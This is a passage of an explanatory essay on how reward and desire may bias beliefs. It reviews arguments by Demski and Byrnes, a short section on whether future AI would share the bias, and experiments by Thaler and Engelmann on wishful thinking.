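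A layer of beliefs that reward can't change avoids this danger, but Demski finds it unsatisfying. He thinks it odd that an agent should need two separate kinds of learning. He also sees a practical difficulty. No agent can predict everything, so it has to decide what to predict and how much computing power to use, and the right choices depend on what it wants. Strict separation would give up gains like those from the video model that Kang and colleagues trained, which predicted pixels less accurately than its rival but produced better robot policies. Yet once practical concerns can change the belief layer, useless or misleading beliefs may start to gain credit there too. Demski would prefer one system that handled both kinds of learning, but he doesn't have one, and he calls this part of his essay conjectural.

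### How choices select the evidence

Separation also leaves what Byrnes calls a loophole. Reward trains an agent's choices, and those choices determine what data its predictive learning receives. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He can't just decide to believe it, but he can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking too hard about what he is doing. His world model will then acquire the belief by ordinary predictive learning.

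Suppose that 2 percent of news stories about socialists involve violence, and that a reader starts with a correct estimate of this share. If the reader then sees only violent stories, and each one moves the estimate 2 percent of the way toward 1, the estimate will reach about 0.64 after fifty stories. Fifty stories picked at random would leave it at 0.02 on average, even though the reader responded properly to each story in the biased sample too.

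A learner that took its own search into account would conclude only that people who search for violence find it. The deception therefore depends on the third step, in which the reader avoids thinking about how they chose the stories. Avoiding that thought is a choice about attention, so reward can train it too.

The loophole also protects beliefs that a person already holds. Doubting an opinion can be unpleasant because friends might think less of the doubter, or because it takes work to rebuild an understanding of the subject. Byrnes argues that people learn from experience that honestly engaging with a good argument sometimes leads to doubt. Anticipating that unpleasantness makes the argument itself unappealing, so they don't read it carefully. This resembles an ugh field, except that the person may stay comfortable and keep reading about the subject, as long as they read the side they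 agree with.

### Why looking for flaws is unpleasant

Byrnes uses "valence" for the brain's signal of how good or bad a thought seems, all things considered. People tend to continue thoughts with positive valence and drop those with negative valence. He assumes that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts.

Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind while searching for a plausible beginning. The pleasant ending adds positive valence to every thought along the way, which keeps the search going. An engineer looking for flaws in a new widget has to keep the ending "and then the widget fails" in mind. A flaw would be embarrassing and would mean more work, so this ending makes every thought in the search unpleasant. The table gives illustrative values, with the effort of thinking set at −1.

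| Search | Valence of the ending | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could the coconut open? | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| How could my widget fail? | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| How could their widget fail? | +3 | −1 | +2 |

The last row explains why organisations give the job to a "red team", a separate group whose members are assigned to find flaws in a plan and want to find them. Byrnes also suggests that people on their own can make being wrong less painful and take pride in checking their plans. If the ending improves from −3 to −1 and pride adds 3, the engineer's search totals +1 and continues.

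This account differs from PhilGoetz's backward planner, which accepts a belief because a plan needs it. Byrnes's engineer might judge each possible flaw fairly once it came to mind, but is overconfident because so few come to mind.

Anxious people seem to do the opposite. A parent whose child has missed a curfew may imagine an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. Byrnes accepts this as a counterexample to the rule that a pleasant ending drives the search. He thinks few such parents secretly want to be proven right about the danger. His explanation is that anxiety holds attention involuntarily, as a bad itch does. The parent drops each thought because it is unpleasant, but the anxiety remains, so the next thought is about it too.

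In a reply to the LessWrong post *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Byrnes describes involuntary attention as a makeshift defence against the habit of ignoring unpleasant possibilities. The defence is clumsy because a parent who imagines disasters for an hour gets no new evidence about where their child is.

The post offers a rival explanation. Its example is someone who is still playing a strategy game at 10 p.m., knows it is time for bed, and thinks that this turn isn't a natural place to stop. According to the post, a short-sighted planner in the brain looks for any output that will keep the good feelings coming, including excuses that will satisfy a newer, longer-range planner. Byrnes thinks no such conflict is necessary, because a system that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn by itself to avoid thinking about unpleasant ones. A commenter raised a harder case for the post, the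 gambler who overrates the next lottery ticket. Overrating it brings no quick benefit unless the belief itself counts as one, as economic models of anticipation assume.

Although searching for flaws is unpleasant, most people have no trouble checking honestly whether they packed an umbrella. Byrnes explains that someone who is wrong about the umbrella gets wet, and after this happens enough times, reward has trained a habit of checking. An error about politics usually has no direct effect on the person who makes it, so the habit doesn't form. He thinks prediction markets, where people bet on events, could help a little by making people lose money when they are wrong. In his account, reward discourages people from looking at bad news but also trains them to look when ignoring it soon hurts.

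### Feelings and guesses that serve as data

Desire can also influence a purely predictive model because feelings are among the things the model predicts. Byrnes treats valence as a sense, like hunger or balance, and argues that the brain uses it when grouping similar things into concepts. A person who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is therefore more likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. A favourable impression can be evidence, since a company that makes good mufflers probably makes good tires too. But it misleads people when they mistake a judgement based partly on their feelings for a plain description of the world. Keeping reward out of belief training would not prevent this, because the model would still receive feelings as observations.

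A subtler problem arises when a predictor learns from its own guesses. Byrnes's theory of the brain includes a "long-term predictor" that works this way. Its core circuit learns to predict a signal a fraction of a second in advance. Most of the time, the brainstem has no independent information about what that signal should be, so it sends the circuit's output back as the target. Occasionally something definite happens, and the brainstem overrides the output with a target of its own.

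Suppose a person feels cold and goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. For thirty seconds, nothing confirms that this was a good idea. The person keeps climbing because the predictor's output is high and the brainstem accepts it. The warmth of the sweater then overrides that output. The idea of getting the sweater was in mind the whole time, so a correction at the end changes what the predictor will output from the first step next time.

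Between overrides, a steady guess matches its target even if the guess is wrong. If the guess is 0.8, the overrides average 0.2 and each one closes a tenth of the gap, ten overrides will lower the guess to about 0.41. That could take ten minutes or ten years, depending on how often they come. Another commenter on *Why Motivated Reasoning?* similarly says that reality affects the brain's reward predictions only when something proves them wrong, which seldom happens on complex questions.

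This kind of self-confirmation preserves errors but does not push guesses upward. When a hopeful thought raises the guess from 0.2 to 0.8, the new guess becomes the target for the earlier one, which rises a little. But if the hope fades before any override, the lower guess becomes the target for the hopeful one, which falls by a similar amount. A steady drift toward optimism would need something else, such as overrides that are too high. This can happen because an override can depend on other predictions. For example, a person lying alone in bed can laugh at a funny thought and enjoy it, although nothing good has happened around them.

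An agent that can try things soon corrects beliefs that are too hopeful, but ones that are too gloomy last, as they did with the unopened letters. Someone who is afraid of heights climbs down from a ladder before anything can correct the fear. On Byrnes's reading, exposure therapy works because the person stays on the ladder until the brainstem overrides the alarm. Opinions that nobody acts on don't get tested, so they can stay too hopeful or too gloomy indefinitely.

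### Whether future AI would share the bias

Byrnes expects that in any practical general AI, desires will influence beliefs to some extent. He argues that if an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to its own thinking, including the choice of what to learn about, its desires can influence its beliefs through that thinking. If it can't, he doubts that it will ever do innovative science as well as people do. He puts GPT-4 and the theoretical agent AIXItl in this second group. A language model that chooses its own searches and sources would belong at least partly in the first.

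Like Demski's complaint about the protected layer, the argument holds that an agent that can't direct its learning toward what matters will learn badly. Byrnes calls his version pretty watertight, but it shows only that the bias is possible, and his doubt about systems without this freedom is a prediction. He also suspects that the bias may not matter much, because a sufficiently intelligent system would see that accurate beliefs are useful and develop habits to correct its own distortions, as some people do. If those habits form the way umbrella checking does, they should be weakest where errors have no quick consequences for the system.

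### Tests on people

If pleasant beliefs are rewarding and reward trains beliefs, people should trust good news more than bad news. The economist Michael Thaler tested this in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) with 1,521 participants, who made 5,692 judgements. One question asked what percentage of children with a particular leukaemia survive at least five years. Each participant gave a median guess, one they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and rated the chance that the message came from a source that always told the truth rather than one that always lied.

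If the guess is the median, the answer is equally likely to be above or below it, so the truthful source and the lying source are equally likely to say "higher". The direction of the message is therefore no evidence of which source sent it, and anyone who finds "higher" more believable on this question is favouring good news.

| Kind of message | Extra trust, in percentage points | Standard error |
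|---|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| News that favours the participant's party | +5.3 | 0.8 |
| News that the participant did better than they guessed | +8.5 | 2.7 |

The first result is precise enough to make an effect larger than about 1.2 points unlikely. There was also no sign that optimists and pessimists were cancelling each other out. Thaler asked 167 other people which news makes people happier, and 69 percent chose the good news, though this measured their expectations, not anyone's actual feelings.

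On the reward-trained account, this result is evidence that mild pleasure is not enough to train a belief. Separate predictive learning explains it more naturally, especially since participants had no choice about what they read. But full separation does not easily explain the other two rows. Years of reading only friendly news could have shifted a participant's guess, but shouldn't affect how much they trust a message once they have given an honest median. Something else must have influenced the judgement itself, such as participants being more willing to look for reasons why a welcome message might be true.

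Thaler attributes this bias to the uses of beliefs about one's party and one's own ability, such as persuading others and protecting self-image. Reward could have trained the bias if participants' friends had approved of loyal opinions for years, but the experiment didn't examine how participants acquired it.

Engelmann and colleagues did find wishful thinking where the only apparent benefit was relief. In the later versions of their experiment, as in the one with striped patches and electric shocks, participants had to identify a pattern that might mean they would be harmed within seconds. The table gives the estimated loss of accuracy on threatening patterns.

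| Threat | Task | Participants | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | One striped patch | 60 | 4.1 |
| Losing money | One striped patch | 221 | 16.5 |
| Losing money | Eight patches in a row | 426 | 4.3 |
| Losing money | Counting coloured dots | 407 | 8.5 |

Across all 1,114 participants, accuracy was 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat removed almost a third of people's advantage over chance. The shift in average belief was smaller. In the shock experiment, participants gave the dangerous pattern an average probability of 48.6 percent, when the correct figure was 50 percent.

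Selection of evidence can't easily explain the results with single patches, because each patch disappeared in about the time people need just to begin an eye movement. If the bias came from reward, it must have affected how people interpreted or remembered what they had seen. The participants also didn't have to persuade anyone, so these results don't fit well with the idea that people deceive themselves mainly to convince others.

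Engelmann and colleagues expected participants to weigh relief against the prize for accuracy, so that a larger threatened loss would increase the bias and a larger prize would reduce it. In the first experiment with money, raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased reported anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. The bias grew by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Larger prizes had not reduced the bias, except among people who worked harder at counting dots.

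A habit trained by reward over many years would also ignore newly announced stakes, because reward training responds only to rewards the agent has received. The bias did look like a lasting trait. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking separately in two halves of each participant's trials, and the two measures had a correlation of around 0.5. Some participants consistently leaned the opposite way. But stable differences between people could equally be innate, and the bias did not respond to the shocks and losses participants experienced during the experiments.

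In the fifth experiment, 600 people faced either losses or gains. Participants were wishful about losses but slightly pessimistic about gains. This is the hardest result for a simple reward-trained account to explain. An agent whose beliefs are trained by increases in its value estimate should respond to losses and gains in the same way, since believing that it will keep a pound raises the estimate as much as believing that it will win one. Earlier laboratory studies, nearly all of which used gains, found wishful thinking only sometimes.

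Fear may explain the difference. Participants who reported more anxiety also showed more wishful thinking, and a shock in the next few seconds is far more frightening than a statistic about strangers. Relief would then be a stronger reward than hope, which could reconcile these experiments with Thaler's. The link between anxiety and wishful thinking also complicates Byrnes's view that anxiety protects people from ignoring bad news, because anxiety might keep their attention on a threat and still make them more likely to decide that the threat isn't there.
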